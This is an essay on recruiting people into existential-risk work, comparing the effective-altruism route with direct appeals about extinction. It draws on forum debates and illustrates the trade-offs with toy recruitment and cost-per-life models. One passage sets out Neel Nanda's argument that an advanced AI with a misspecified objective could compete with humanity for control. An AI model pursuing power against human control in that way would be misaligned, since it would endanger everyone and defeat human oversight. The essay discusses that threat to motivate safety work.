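# Recruiting people into existential-risk work: through effective altruism or by direct appeal

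## What are the two routes into existential-risk work?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bio(un)ethical's podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad* defines the term in much the same way, though Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that people in this field often overestimate the danger. The usual candidates are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if the population stayed at eight billion.

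Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk and covers any risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The difference matters for recruitment because a person can spend a career on pandemics or nuclear weapons with only the broader category in mind.

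People enter existential-risk work by two main routes. Some take the altruism-first route, where they become involved in effective altruism through its general principles or its other causes and later turn to existential risk. Others take the direct route because they accept that extinction is a real danger and would be terrible, and they need no prior commitment to effective altruism.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members call each broad problem they might work on a cause area. The encyclopedia article *Effective altruism* lists global health and development, inequality, animal welfare and risks to humanity's long-term survival among the popular ones. It treats impartiality, the principle that a stranger's interests matter as much as a neighbour's, as the movement's defining feature. Since the causes compete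 for the same people and money, members often change their minds about which comes first. Changing causes after joining is called cause switching, and the altruism-first route depends on it.

People concerned about global poverty usually come to focus on extinction through longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority (in its strong form, the most important one). The philosopher Peter Singer argues that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He also argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe the same help to children dying of cheaply preventable diseases abroad. Longtermists add that distance in time makes no difference either. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small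 reduction in its probability could outweigh a great deal of present good.

People may reject any of these steps, but the conclusion does not depend on all of them. Someone who gives no weight to future people can still want to prevent the deaths of everyone now living. A longtermist can also care little about extinction as such. Some organisations work on how good the long-term future will be rather than how long it will last.

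### From malaria nets to AI safety

Effective altruism began with charity. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends the few that do the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can followed at Oxford in 2009, and its members pledged a tenth of their income to charities that help the global poor. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by an early supporter turned critic, describes the two ideas of that period: people who live comfortably in rich countries should give to the world's poorest, and choosing the right charity matters as much as giving at all.

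A shift in focus from money to careers later mattered for existential risk. In 2011 William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can and then a philosophy doctoral student at Oxford, helped start 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their working lives. Its name is the rough number of hours in a career. That October he emailed the team to say they needed a word for someone who lives this way. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that he disliked the current term, "do-gooder". More than a dozen people joined the search for a better one.

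Outside that group the matter stayed open for some time. The blog post *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) lists eight names then in use. Seven of them, including "Smart Giving", "Optimal Philanthropy" and "Efficient Charity", refer to giving, philanthropy, aid or charity. Only "Effective Altruism" could cover anything besides donations, and an update to the post records that the community had settled on it by February 2013. None of the six groups the post gives as examples of the movement worked on human extinction.

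At first the career advice still centred on donations. A talented graduate might "earn to give" by taking a job in finance and donating much of the salary. According to *Buying Good*, an essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 80,000 Hours now recommends working directly on a problem if that fits a person's skills, and earning to give only for people it suits especially well. Once members chose their jobs by the same reasoning they had applied to charities, the movement could supply researchers and policy staff as well as money.

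Existential-risk research began separately from effective altruism, and earlier. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper defining and classifying existential risks, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study them. His argument was longtermist years before the word existed. Toby Ord, the other founder of Giving What We Can, also did research at the institute, so students who came to Oxford interested in causes such as malaria nets could easily be drawn into discussions about extinction.

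34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, dates the longtermists' interest in biosecurity to 2014. It reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder close to the movement, gave $40 million to Johns Hopkins University and other institutions for pandemic research in the years before COVID-19. AI has since become the dominant concern. Berkey, an early member whom the magazine interviewed, found himself far from the centre of the movement he had joined. He said that to a longtermist, global poverty becomes "a rounding error". Effective altruism remains a small part of charity as a whole, and its affiliates make up a large part of the field only in a few niches, including AI safety and biosecurity.

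### The rationalists

One large group, the rationalist community, fits neither route neatly. It formed around LessWrong, a website about good reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, after years of writing about the dangers of AI. Readers could find his and Bostrom's arguments there without first taking an interest in global poverty, but few had come because of a direct warning about extinction. Many came for essays on probability and bias, learned about AI risk there, and then discovered effective altruism through the same site.

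*A taxonomy of EA origin stories* (2015) gives counts from the 2014 EA Survey, part of a recurring open survey of the effective altruism community that Rethink Priorities now analyses. Respondents most often first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong (257), compared with 126 who heard of it from a friend and 43 who named Singer's TED talk. On a separate question that allowed several answers, 316 people said LessWrong had helped to draw them in, and 113 said the same of Singer. The counts cover only those who answered the survey, which the organisers had posted on LessWrong and in Facebook groups. A commenter familiar with the method guessed that it had reached between a quarter and a half of the movement, with LessWrong readers overrepresented.

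Even after a heavy discount for that, the figures count against the simple story in which a person reads Singer, gives to malaria charities and is later persuaded about AI. Some early members must have known the AI arguments before they knew the term "effective altruism". Counting them under the altruism-first route because they later identified with effective altruism on an EA Survey would credit the movement with persuading people whom LessWrong had already persuaded.

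### The exchange of 2022

The question of which route recruits better came up on the EA Forum in the week of 28 August 2022. Parth Thaya (2022), a co-founder of the effective altruism chapter at Microsoft, argued in *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* that using one name for existential-risk work and other causes turns people away from both. Some people would work to prevent extinction for reasons unrelated to future generations, while others want to help the poor or animals but find a movement preoccupied with AI. Thaya suggested either a new umbrella name, with effective altruism as one part of the movement, or a separate movement for preventing extinction that would exist alongside effective altruism, much as the rationalist community does.

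He took the example from his own talks at Microsoft. In an hour, he could explain that some charities are far more effective than others and that there is good evidence about which ones. To move on to longtermism, he would have to tell the same audience that the poverty work he had just urged them to support was no longer the priority, and that the measurement he had just praised was mostly unavailable for longtermist work. He feared that people who looked up the movement afterwards would feel duped.

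A commenter argued that someone who already puts existential risk first should above all avoid interfering with the "pipeline" from effective altruism to existential risk. The commenter also strongly favoured building movements around single causes, since these would recruit different people.

Thaya replied that the pipeline was a product of history. He wrote that nobody designing a way to recruit people for existential-risk work from scratch would start them on Peter Singer and then persuade them to count future people and do the sums. He expected it would work better to appeal to the ordinary sense that the end of the world would be bad. But he thought that closing the old route would be "quite bad". He named one recruit in its favour, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November and whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

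Another participant pointed out that many people who had come through effective altruism were sceptical of existential risk at first. They had needed to find only one of the movement's causes convincing to join, and could change causes later. The participant thought this made the route more effective in practice than it seems in theory.

That is a fair answer to Thaya's point about design. A route that nobody would have planned may still work well, and its odd history is no evidence of how many people it brings in. Many former sceptics came through, but we can't tell from that how many people were invited, how many left on the way, or how many of those who never joined would have responded to a plain statement of the danger. Thaya argued elsewhere in the thread that people driven off by the longtermist message are no longer around to be met, so the losses will always seem small to anyone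 looking around the movement.

One commenter in the thread arrived through GiveWell's recommended charities, took several years to come round to prioritizing existential risk, and never felt misled. Thaya's partner arrived through a similar appeal, saw the shift to existential risk as a bait and switch, and stayed with the charities. Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a conversion rate, but they show the two outcomes an estimate would have to count.

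Thaya had written that he worries about these risks mainly because he does not want himself or the people he cares about to come to harm. One critic responded by estimating how much one person's work could reduce the danger. Suppose that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe this century, that the whole field of AI safety removes a tenth of the risk, and that one person does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. That person then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. Across some seven billion people, this saves 7,000 lives in expectation, which is an excellent use of a career. But it lowers the worker's own chance of death by only one in a million, and by the critic's figures, twenty minutes of moderate exercise would lower it more. Thaya largely agreed about careers, but answered that public and government support matters too, and that people naturally want to save humanity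 without any theory about future generations.

The critic's calculation weakens the case for a purely selfish appeal, which is only one version of the direct route. A direct appeal can also be altruistic, such as "Everyone alive could die, and you could help to stop it," without requiring people to commit to effective altruism first.

### What "recruits better" could mean

Behind much of this disagreement lies the lack of a shared measure. The simplest is yield, the share of people reached by a recruiting effort who go on to do existential-risk work. Suppose that an introduction to effective altruism reaches a group of people, that a share *j* of them joins the movement, and that a share *s* of those who join later moves to existential risk. The yield of the altruism-first route is then *j* × *s*. If the direct route has a yield of *d*, it wins on numbers only when

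*d* > *j* × *s*.

If, for illustration, *j* is 6% and *s* is 25%, then of 1,000 people who hear the introduction, 60 join and 15 of these eventually work on existential risk. To do better, a direct appeal to the same 1,000 people must bring in more than 15 of them, or 1.5%. If a direct appeal yields 1% and *j* is still 6%, the altruism-first route does better when more than a sixth of those who join (about 17%) switch. Thaya's scepticism amounts to a guess that *j* × *s* is low compared with what *d* could be. The reply about former sceptics is evidence that *s* is well above zero.

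A count of people now in the field cannot settle the matter, because it depends on both yield and reach. In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023), a grantmaker who favours more direct outreach, acknowledges that in 2022 few full-time workers had come through the existential-risk frame alone. That could be because *d* is tiny, or because *d* is large but hardly anyone had tried the direct appeal. "Reached" must also mean the same thing for both routes, since eight weeks of seminars on effective altruism are not comparable to one alarming article.

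Yield doesn't account for the cost of reaching people. Suppose the altruism-first route keeps its invented yield of 1.5% and costs $50 per person reached, while the direct route yields only 1% but costs $20 per person reached. Each recruit would then cost about $3,300 through the altruism-first route and $2,000 through the direct route, so the direct route would be cheaper per recruit despite its lower yield.

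It also leaves out what would have happened anyway. A counterfactual recruit is someone who would not have entered the work without the recruiting effort, and only these recruits should count in the effort's favour. If a direct appeal to machine-learning students brings in 18 people, 10 of whom were about to enter the field regardless, its real contribution is 8. An altruism-first programme that brings in 15 people, 12 of whom had dismissed the subject, has done more. Former sceptics matter most in this comparison, though some of them might have come round by another path once AI was in the news every day.

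Recruits differ in skill, in judgement, in how long they take to start existential-risk work and in whether they stay. Bankman-Fried is a reminder that a recruit can do more harm than good. Someone who takes several years to move from malaria nets to AI safety does no existential-risk work in the meantime, and the delay matters more the sooner one expects the danger to arrive. However, the 45 people in the first example who joined effective altruism and never switched may be saving lives through its other causes. Whether that counts depends on whether the aim is to staff one field or to do good in general.

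All of this assumes that both messages go to the same people, but recruiters could send different messages to different audiences. Suppose, again with invented yields, that one audience is 1,000 student charity volunteers and another is 1,000 software engineers. The altruism-first route recruits 4% of the volunteers and 0.2% of the engineers, while the direct route recruits 1% and 2%. Using only the altruism-first message on both groups brings in 42 people, and using only the direct message brings in 30, so a comparison of totals would favour effective altruism. Giving each group the message that suits it brings in 60. The best policy may well be to run both routes, provided that recruiters can tell the audiences apart and that neither message makes people less receptive to the other.

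Something like this division already exists for AI. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) observes that AI safety now has a much stronger supply of people than related problems such as preventing AI-enabled coups. It credits MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and similar fellowships. Many student groups blend the two messages. An organiser at Georgia Tech told Thaya that the group's opening pitch mentions existential risk alongside global poverty and animal welfare, and that students still sign up. A student who joins after that pitch and goes into AI safety has come through effective altruism, but may never have switched causes.

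## Why might a direct appeal work better?

In February 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, proposed taking most of the moral philosophy out of introductions to effective altruism. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, replaced it with two factual claims: within his lifetime AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance. A person who accepts either claim, he argued, has reason enough to work on the problem, whatever they believe about future generations. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

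1. AI or engineered disease has a chance of about that size of killing everyone within the lifetime of people now alive.
2. A chance of that size is terrible on almost any moral view.
3. More people working on the problem would make the chance smaller.
4. Few people work on it now.
5. So people with suitable skills have strong reason to work on it.

Nothing in the list depends on people who do not yet exist. Most of us already expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand, and we don't need a theory of the long-term future to do so. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, in Slow Boring, and *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, on the EA Forum, reach the same conclusion.

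Nanda offered himself as an example. He cares more about people alive now than about distant generations and does not really call himself a longtermist, yet he found that this made almost no difference to what he did. Vanessa, a commenter on Zabel's post, has made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission, though she cares far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers and is not sure that she counts as an effective altruist. She would gladly work with talented people who joined only because they found the mathematics interesting.

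So people can do this work without the philosophy. It is less clear from Nanda's case whether they would take it up without the movement, because he also wrote that spending time around effective altruists makes AI safety feel more motivating and "high-status". A direct appeal would need another source of that motivation and status.

### How likely is extinction?

Nanda's case about AI starts from the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence under severe constraints, such as limited energy and the width of the birth canal, so engineers may well manage it too, and they need not stop at the human level. Gorillas survive largely because humans allow it, and humans could come to depend on AI in the same way. Engineers also find it hard to specify the right objective for an AI system. A system that had superhuman abilities, could plan and understood what power would make possible might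 then have an incentive to compete with humanity for control. Nanda's own estimate of the risk was 10–20%, with high uncertainty, but he argued only for 1% because that was enough for his case.

He asked readers to imagine COVID-19 with the 30% fatality rate of smallpox. Some laboratories try to make dangerous flu strains transmissible between people, and some companies that synthesise DNA would not stop a customer from ordering smallpox. He was less sure about this risk, because biology is not his field and a pathogen would have to reach people in bunkers and submarines to kill everyone.

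Some readers rejected the numbers. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Nanda's post suggested that the 1% might really be one in a billion, arguing that each gain in intelligence might take exponentially more computing power and that better reasoning is of little use where data are missing, as in weather forecasting. Others replied that people can copy software in vast numbers, unlike human minds, so an AI could be dangerous before it matched human intelligence. They also pointed out that small differences in ability between scientists seem to produce large differences in what they discover. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, and nobody in the exchange derived a probability that the other side would have to accept.

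On the EA Forum, a sceptic said they had seen many estimates in this field that were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, and that they were not persuaded by any sentence beginning "even if there's a 1% chance". Nanda replied that an estimate can be wrong in either direction, and asked why doubt should favour doing nothing. The two eventually agreed that a bare "what if" is no reason to act, but that someone who has examined the question and is confident of at least a 1% chance can reasonably act on it.

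A newcomer has not examined the question, though. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), who took the risk seriously, admitted that no argument of a few paragraphs supported the estimate they acted on. It came from a feeling built up over years of work, and the commenter could offer other people only testimony. This is a problem for the direct appeal, because a recruiter who relies on the probability alone is asking most newcomers to take an expert's word for it, whereas anyone can test the claim that future people matter against their own moral judgement.

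### What each extra premise costs

Nanda cut the philosophy because a strange argument loses listeners at every step. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 listeners come to believe that the danger is large, and half of those also accept that people thousands of years from now matter as much as people today. A pitch that relies only on the first belief keeps all 30, while one that requires both keeps 15.

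This calculation is less persuasive to people who think the danger is small. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.01% would still expect 800,000 deaths among people now living, but might reasonably work on malaria instead if the AI risk is hard to reduce. Longtermism can make up for a low probability, so a pitch that omits it loses people who would be persuaded only by that argument. Nanda acknowledged that readers who reject his figures may find the moral claims much more important.

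The people arguing had only their own experience to judge whether more listeners struggle with longtermism or with the probabilities. One commenter reported that participants in introductory courses accepted longtermism fairly easily and had more trouble with the probabilities. The commenter also noted that Nanda needed over a page to make the case about AI, while a few sentences would be enough to make the case for caring about future people. Nanda had run such courses and remembered many participants who found longtermism weird. He suspected that some who later called themselves longtermists were deferring to what they thought was the consensus. He added that if participants really did find the philosophy easier, the courses were selecting the wrong people.

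He has a point there, since a course advertised as effective altruism will attract people who enjoy ethical argument, and their reactions are a poor guide to everyone else's. One reader of his post had just finished an eight-week introductory course and got stuck on the weeks about longtermism and existential risk. Disturbed by some implications of the underlying moral theory, this reader had begun to doubt how far they belonged in effective altruism, and thanked Nanda for the reminder that concern about AI and pandemics did not depend on it. But someone who talked fairly often with newcomers commented on Alexander's post that newcomers took longtermism seriously much more readily than the idea that AI might kill them personally.

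Nanda and the commenter with the opposite experience ended up with similar views. Both could accept a course that taught existential risk first and longtermism afterwards. Nanda wanted the course to make clear that people could work on existential risk without accepting longtermism.

### What it costs to save a life

Nanda's minimum figure for the risk from AI is 1%, which in a world of 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Suppose a research programme costs $40 million (an invented figure) and removes one ten-thousandth of that risk. It would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. A commenter on his post put the cost of saving a life through a well-regarded malaria programme at about $4,500, so the two costs are similar even without counting people not yet born.

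In general, if a programme costs *C*, the population is *N*, the probability of extinction is *p*, and the programme removes a fraction *r* of that probability, then

cost per life saved = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *r*).

With *C* at $40 million and *N* at 8 billion, the cost per life varies as follows.

| Probability of extinction | Removes 1/100,000 of the risk | Removes 1/10,000 | Removes 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
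| 0.1% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |

A tenfold error about how much the work achieves matters as much as a tenfold error about the danger. Nanda spent most of his post on the danger and largely took for granted that the work achieves something. Several commenters pressed him on this. One wrote that showing a problem is important isn't enough, because people also need to believe in a plan for solving it. Researchers disagree about whether most of what is called AI safety research makes a bad outcome less likely, and many think that careless work could make it more likely. In that case, *r* is negative and the programme causes more deaths than it prevents.

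Nanda conceded the point about tractability. Pressed by another commenter, he guessed that the movement's combined effort could reduce the risk by about a tenth. He also gave an example, using numbers he said he had made up, in which 10,000 people work on a one-in-a-thousand risk to 10 billion lives and each removes a millionth of that risk. Each worker then saves 10 lives in expectation. A $45,000 donation would save as many at $4,500 a life, and a well-paid engineer could give that much in a few years. But applying his guess of a one-tenth reduction to a 1% risk and 8 billion people gives 800 lives for each of the 10,000 workers. That is 80 times as many, though both sets of numbers come from one short reply.

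Other commenters estimated the cost per life saved for the whole field. One assumed that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or $12,500 for each person now alive who is saved, nearly three times the malaria figure. Counting seven generations instead of one lowered this to about $1,800. Another thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or under $1,250 a life. A third expected that the next $10 billion might well reduce the risk by about one percentage point, or $125 a life, but that further billions would achieve much less. A commenter who had spent some hours on the question concluded that work on catastrophic risks is probably more cost-effective than global health even for people now alive, but by a factor of 10 to 100 at most, so new evidence could easily reverse the ranking.

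Leaving out the philosophy makes the case less robust. If future generations are counted, existential risk stays ahead even when *p* or *r* is wrong by many orders of magnitude. Without them, it still looks like a good bet, but that depends on estimates nobody can yet make well. Nanda partly answered this problem for recruits, though not for donors, by arguing that it is hard to turn money into good researchers. Someone able to do the research would therefore give up a lot by taking an ordinary job and donating the salary.

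A related worry was that the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward, so that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. One commenter argued that humanity either survives or it doesn't, and that a single person's work almost certainly won't decide which. Nanda compared such work to giving up chicken. One shopper probably won't change how many birds a company raises, but occasionally a small fall in demand will lead the company to raise fewer, so the average effect is real. Most political campaigns have the same structure, and few people think it foolish to join one.

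### People who already have a cause

Someone who campaigns against factory farming can accept all of this and still keep working on factory farming. That cause is also important and neglected, as a commenter pointed out, and a 1% chance of disaster does not by itself show that preventing the disaster is the best use of a life. Nanda asked what argument would persuade such a person, since every argument he could think of relied on importance and neglect. The commenter did not know either, and thought some of these people should continue their current work.

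Nanda had written in his post that someone could agree with his arguments and still justifiably prioritize climate change, global poverty or factory farming, though he would disagree. One critic replied that this undermined his conclusion. The critic argued that if longtermism makes extinction the most important problem rather than just a very important one, it is hardly a distraction for people choosing between causes.

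He answered that these disagreements were mostly about facts. He often met people who thought AI safety was delusional, but very rarely met anyone who shared his view of the danger and still ranked another cause higher, except perhaps some animal advocates. As an illustration, he compared a 1% chance of a terrible outcome with a certain outcome a thousand times less bad. The first is ten times worse in expectation. I would not put much weight on his experience of whom he meets, because people who accept the danger but stay in global health have little reason to seek out AI safety researchers. The direct appeal looks best suited to people who have not yet chosen a cause, or who chose one without comparing it with others.

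### Would the recruits do the same work?

Leaving longtermism out of the appeal would be harmless if recruits then did the same work as longtermists. Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists and rationalists read, argued in April 2022 that they nearly always would. The average biosecurity project supported by longtermist funds was meant to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years, and nuclear projects had a similar horizon. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is right, AI that escapes human control might kill potential recruits and everyone they know. He thought opening with the moral value of descendants in the year 30,000 was an inefficient way to make people worry about that risk.

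He looked for a case where longtermists and people who count only the living would choose differently. In his example, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living is then indifferent, while a longtermist prefers to prevent the war. But he had to invent the guaranteed rescue of a billion people to get this result. In a more realistic case, a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which a GiveWell charity could save for $30 million. He doubted that longtermists would ask for $30 million to achieve so little, partly because nobody can reliably calculate such small changes and partly because the money could probably achieve much more. The second reason assumes that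 the risk is cheap to reduce, which Nanda's critics doubted.

His commenters found less contrived cases. Raising a pandemic's death toll from 80% to 81% of humanity would kill another 80 million people, as would raising it from 99% to 100%. Someone concerned only with people now alive should see the two increases as equally bad. A longtermist would see the second as vastly worse, because it also rules out all future generations, and would therefore place much more value on bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation. Another commenter observed that longtermists want to reduce the risk permanently, while someone worried about their own lifetime only needs it reduced for that long.

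The sharpest disagreement is over how fast to develop AI. In a later comment on Nanda's post, a critic supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and that pausing its development for ten years would halve it. The pause would save about 80 million of the people now living, in expectation. But about 68 million people would die each year during the pause, and if AI could have led to treatments that saved them all, the delay would result in 680 million deaths. That assumption about medicine is very generous, but the pause would still lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI could have saved only an eighth of those people. MacAskill had raised a similar worry in his reply to Alexander. He thought that people who learn how powerful AI could be, and who care mainly about the present generation, may decide that the benefits are worth the risk and try to speed up its development.

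Nanda granted that a long pause looks like a much bigger sacrifice to someone who isn't a longtermist. But he doubted that many people value only those now alive, since most also care about their grandchildren and about humanity having a future. He also thought that most of the community's work, such as safety research, testing AI systems and basic regulation, involves no such sacrifice. His own field is interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs, and a person can do it equally well with either motive. Alexander's claim seems right about that kind of work, but it fails for some of the largest policy choices. If a field recruited heavily on fear of personal death, its members might disagree about those choices.

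### Starting afresh

Zabel worried more about the people the argument never reaches than about which premises it needs. She wrote her memo for a retreat in July 2022, when she led the Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) team that made grants to help the longtermist community grow. She asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of their movement, learning that existential risks might be close, and deciding how to recruit people. Like Thaya, she thought that recruiting through effective altruism and the philosophy of the far future would seem overcomplicated.

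Zabel also explained why insiders might fail to see this. They had come in through effective altruism, and people tend to assume that whatever convinced them will convince others. Some had gained standing in the movement through their skill at philosophy and might be unconsciously reluctant to adopt a frame that made less use of it. Their friends and employees were often attached to the old frame too. These are good reasons to discount insiders' confidence in the old frame as a way to recruit people, though they don't show that it works badly.

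The people she hoped to reach nod along to effective altruism, then go and do something they find more exciting. Some may find it too utilitarian, too abstract, or a poor fit for the way they live. Her evidence for this was thin, since she said only that she sometimes saw hints of it. She also reasoned by analogy: people with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare, so such people could probably contribute a lot to existential-risk work too. That is a fair reason to want them, but it is little evidence that a warning of extinction would bring them in.

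She thought the old approach had made more sense when the dangers seemed remote, because people then often needed longtermism to care about them. Since 2012, however, AI had visibly improved, and more credible people had made better arguments for worrying about it. COVID-19 had made human-made pandemics easier to imagine, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many expected. When she published the memo in June 2023, she added that progress in AI now seemed a stronger reason than all the others.

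She therefore predicted that if advanced AI came to seem very close, especially after some alarming incidents and public warnings from prominent people, introducing people to the work through effective altruism would look increasingly convoluted and might put them off. We can test this prediction against the later record of recruiting organisations. Some commenters on her post wanted an even more direct appeal. David Nash thought that more people, particularly senior professionals, were interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk in general.

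Zabel also worried about candour. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general when she was fairly confident that they would end up in one particular place. A commenter, JBentham, replied that it could be just as dishonest to recruit people with reasons that recruiters do not themselves find the most compelling. Another, Arepo, objected that a recruiter who talks about saving you and everyone you love should not then turn out to care little about disasters that kill only 90% of people. Both objections seem right to me, but recruiters can meet them without going back to the old pitch by giving their own reasons, admitting that other people have different ones, and saying which disasters they work on.

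The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that few full-time workers had come through the existential-risk frame alone. In 2023 she noted that this had seemed truer a year earlier, but she gave no count for either year. She therefore proposed only a medium-sized shift of recruiting effort toward direct appeals for a few years, along with many experiments with different messages and continued work to maintain effective altruism as a strong way in.

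## Why might starting from general altruism work better?

Zabel wanted recruiters to keep effective altruism strong as a way in, because she expected it to go on appealing to many able people. Zabel also listed five objections to her own proposal:

1. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable existential-risk work came from effective altruism, even allowing for how much recruiting went through it.
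2. The movement is still very unsure which strategies do the most good, so patience and a concern for truth matter.
3. Effective altruism has likeable ideas and success stories, and these make existential risk seem less weird.
4. Existential risk is not a natural way to present the work either, and recruiters should name a single field such as AI safety or biosecurity.
5. Some people particularly want those who work near very powerful technology to have altruistic, cosmopolitan values.

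The objection about naming a single field favours an even more direct appeal. Zabel agreed that recruiters should do some of that, but thought a broader label still helped to explain background ideas, such as how existential risks differ from other global catastrophes. The other objections favour starting from altruism. That route may bring in more people, and those people may do the work better or notice sooner when it needs to change.

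### More than one way in

A participant in the 2022 exchange pointed out that a newcomer to effective altruism needs to care about only one of its causes. They can become interested in the others later, whereas a direct appeal often has only one chance to persuade someone.

Fear of extinction also doesn't motivate everyone. A psychology professor who commented on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* agreed with Alexander that talk of extinction grabs more attention, but suspected that many people would respond better to a hopeful picture of the future. For example, a devout Christian who believes that nearly all experience comes in the afterlife may not much mind dying early, but might still care that far more souls could one day exist. The professor called for someone to test this hunch, and was defending longtermism rather than effective altruism in general. But the same Christian may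 already give to the poor, and an introduction that begins with global poverty would suit them better than a warning about AI.

How much the extra entrances are worth depends on how many people later move. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people hear a broad introduction. Ten join because of existential risk, and 50 join because of poverty or animals. A direct appeal to the same 1,000 would win the same ten, plus 12 others whom talk of charity would have bored or put off, making 22. If a tenth of the 50 later change causes, the broad introduction yields 15 people and loses. If four-tenths change, it yields 30 and wins. In general, the broad introduction does better when

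*m* × *o* > *e*,

where *o* is the number who join for other causes, *m* is the share of them who later move, and *e* is the number whom only the direct appeal would have reached. Here *m* has to exceed 24%.

Personal histories are a poor guide to *m*. *General support for “General EA”*, which argues for keeping one movement for all the causes, uses its author's own path through those causes as a case study. As Thaya had warned, such accounts leave out the people who drifted away.

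There is also reason to think that *e* is not small. Every route into the movement carries the word "altruism", and Thaya thought the word itself kept people out. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* lists Elon Musk, the former British government adviser Dominic Cummings and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as people who give existential risk high priority without aligning themselves with effective altruists. Thaya expected that many talented people would take up the work only as a well-paid, high-status career, and he thought an altruistic label made it awkward to offer them that kind of career.

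Zabel's point about success stories also applies here. People may listen to a movement that can point to children saved from malaria when they would not listen to one warning of the apocalypse. But she argued that the gap in public image between effective altruism and existential risk had recently closed a lot, perhaps entirely, and that using global health's good reputation can hurt the people who earned it. Some people working on poverty and animals already felt that the existential-risk side was damaging their reputations and crowding them out of the movement's conferences.

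She did not answer her own observation that so many people had come through effective altruism. Of the points in her list, it comes closest to evidence about numbers, but it is one well-placed grantmaker's impression, and she gave no figures. Like any count of people in the field, it depends on both how many people each approach reached and what fraction of them joined. Her surprise suggests that the share who came through effective altruism was higher than the recruiting effort alone would explain.

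### Preparation or selection?

Effective altruists already compare causes by scale and care about distant strangers, and many arguments for existential-risk work rely on both. Many are also used to calculating expected value by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. Someone who already thinks this way has fewer new ideas to accept than someone who has never compared charities.

One of Nanda's critics argued that people who become convinced that the long-term future matters may have more patience for claims about AI, because they have a reason to look hard at anything that might end that future. Nanda had assumed that a listener will accept only so many weird ideas, so a recruiter should focus on the probability of extinction. The critic doubted that this limit was fixed. Every committed longtermist the critic knew thought the size of the risk was worth working out, though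 the critic admitted that other factors could explain this.

Nanda replied that people judge a moral claim partly by what it would require of them, and accept it more readily once they can see something useful to do. The critic had seen this in people who learned about longtermism before existential risk. They tended to agree with longtermism and then ask whether anyone could do anything about it. So accepting the moral idea does not always move a person closer to working on existential risk.

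A harder problem is that the course may not have made anyone more receptive. The critic described those who sign up for introductory programmes as strongly self-selected for their interest in ethics and in setting priorities, and such people might have accepted the case for existential risk easily anyway. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students already care about scale and about strangers, and that 20% of them would accept the case the first time they heard it, compared with 1% of the other 900. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 take a course on effective altruism that has no effect on them. If everyone then hears the case, ten of those 50 accept it, or 20%. Of the 950 who did not take the course, 19 accept it, or 2%. The course appears to have made people ten times as receptive, but the whole difference comes from who signed up.

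To test whether the general course prepares people for existential-risk work or only selects them, an organiser could assign applicants at random to two equal groups. One group would take the course and then hear about existential risk, and the other would hear about it straight away. If the same share of each group went on to do the work, the course would have selected people without preparing them.

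In Nanda's simple model of how selection loses recruits, people differ in how easily they could be persuaded of longtermism and, separately, of the danger. The two traits are only partly correlated, so a recruiter who wants people to work on the danger should select for the second and ignore the first. In the example of the 1,000 invented students, which has general altruism in place of longtermism, 29 would accept the case, but the course reached ten of them and missed the other 19.

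Selection can still be useful. The critic thought that the effective altruism label attracted analytical thinkers and people who wanted to spend their careers helping others, and could not see how to remove the unwanted filtering without losing these people. If that is right, the argument is now about the suitability of recruits rather than their number. A filter doesn't create recruits, but it saves effort by finding good ones, provided that a simpler filter, such as an entrance test for an AI safety course, would not find them too.

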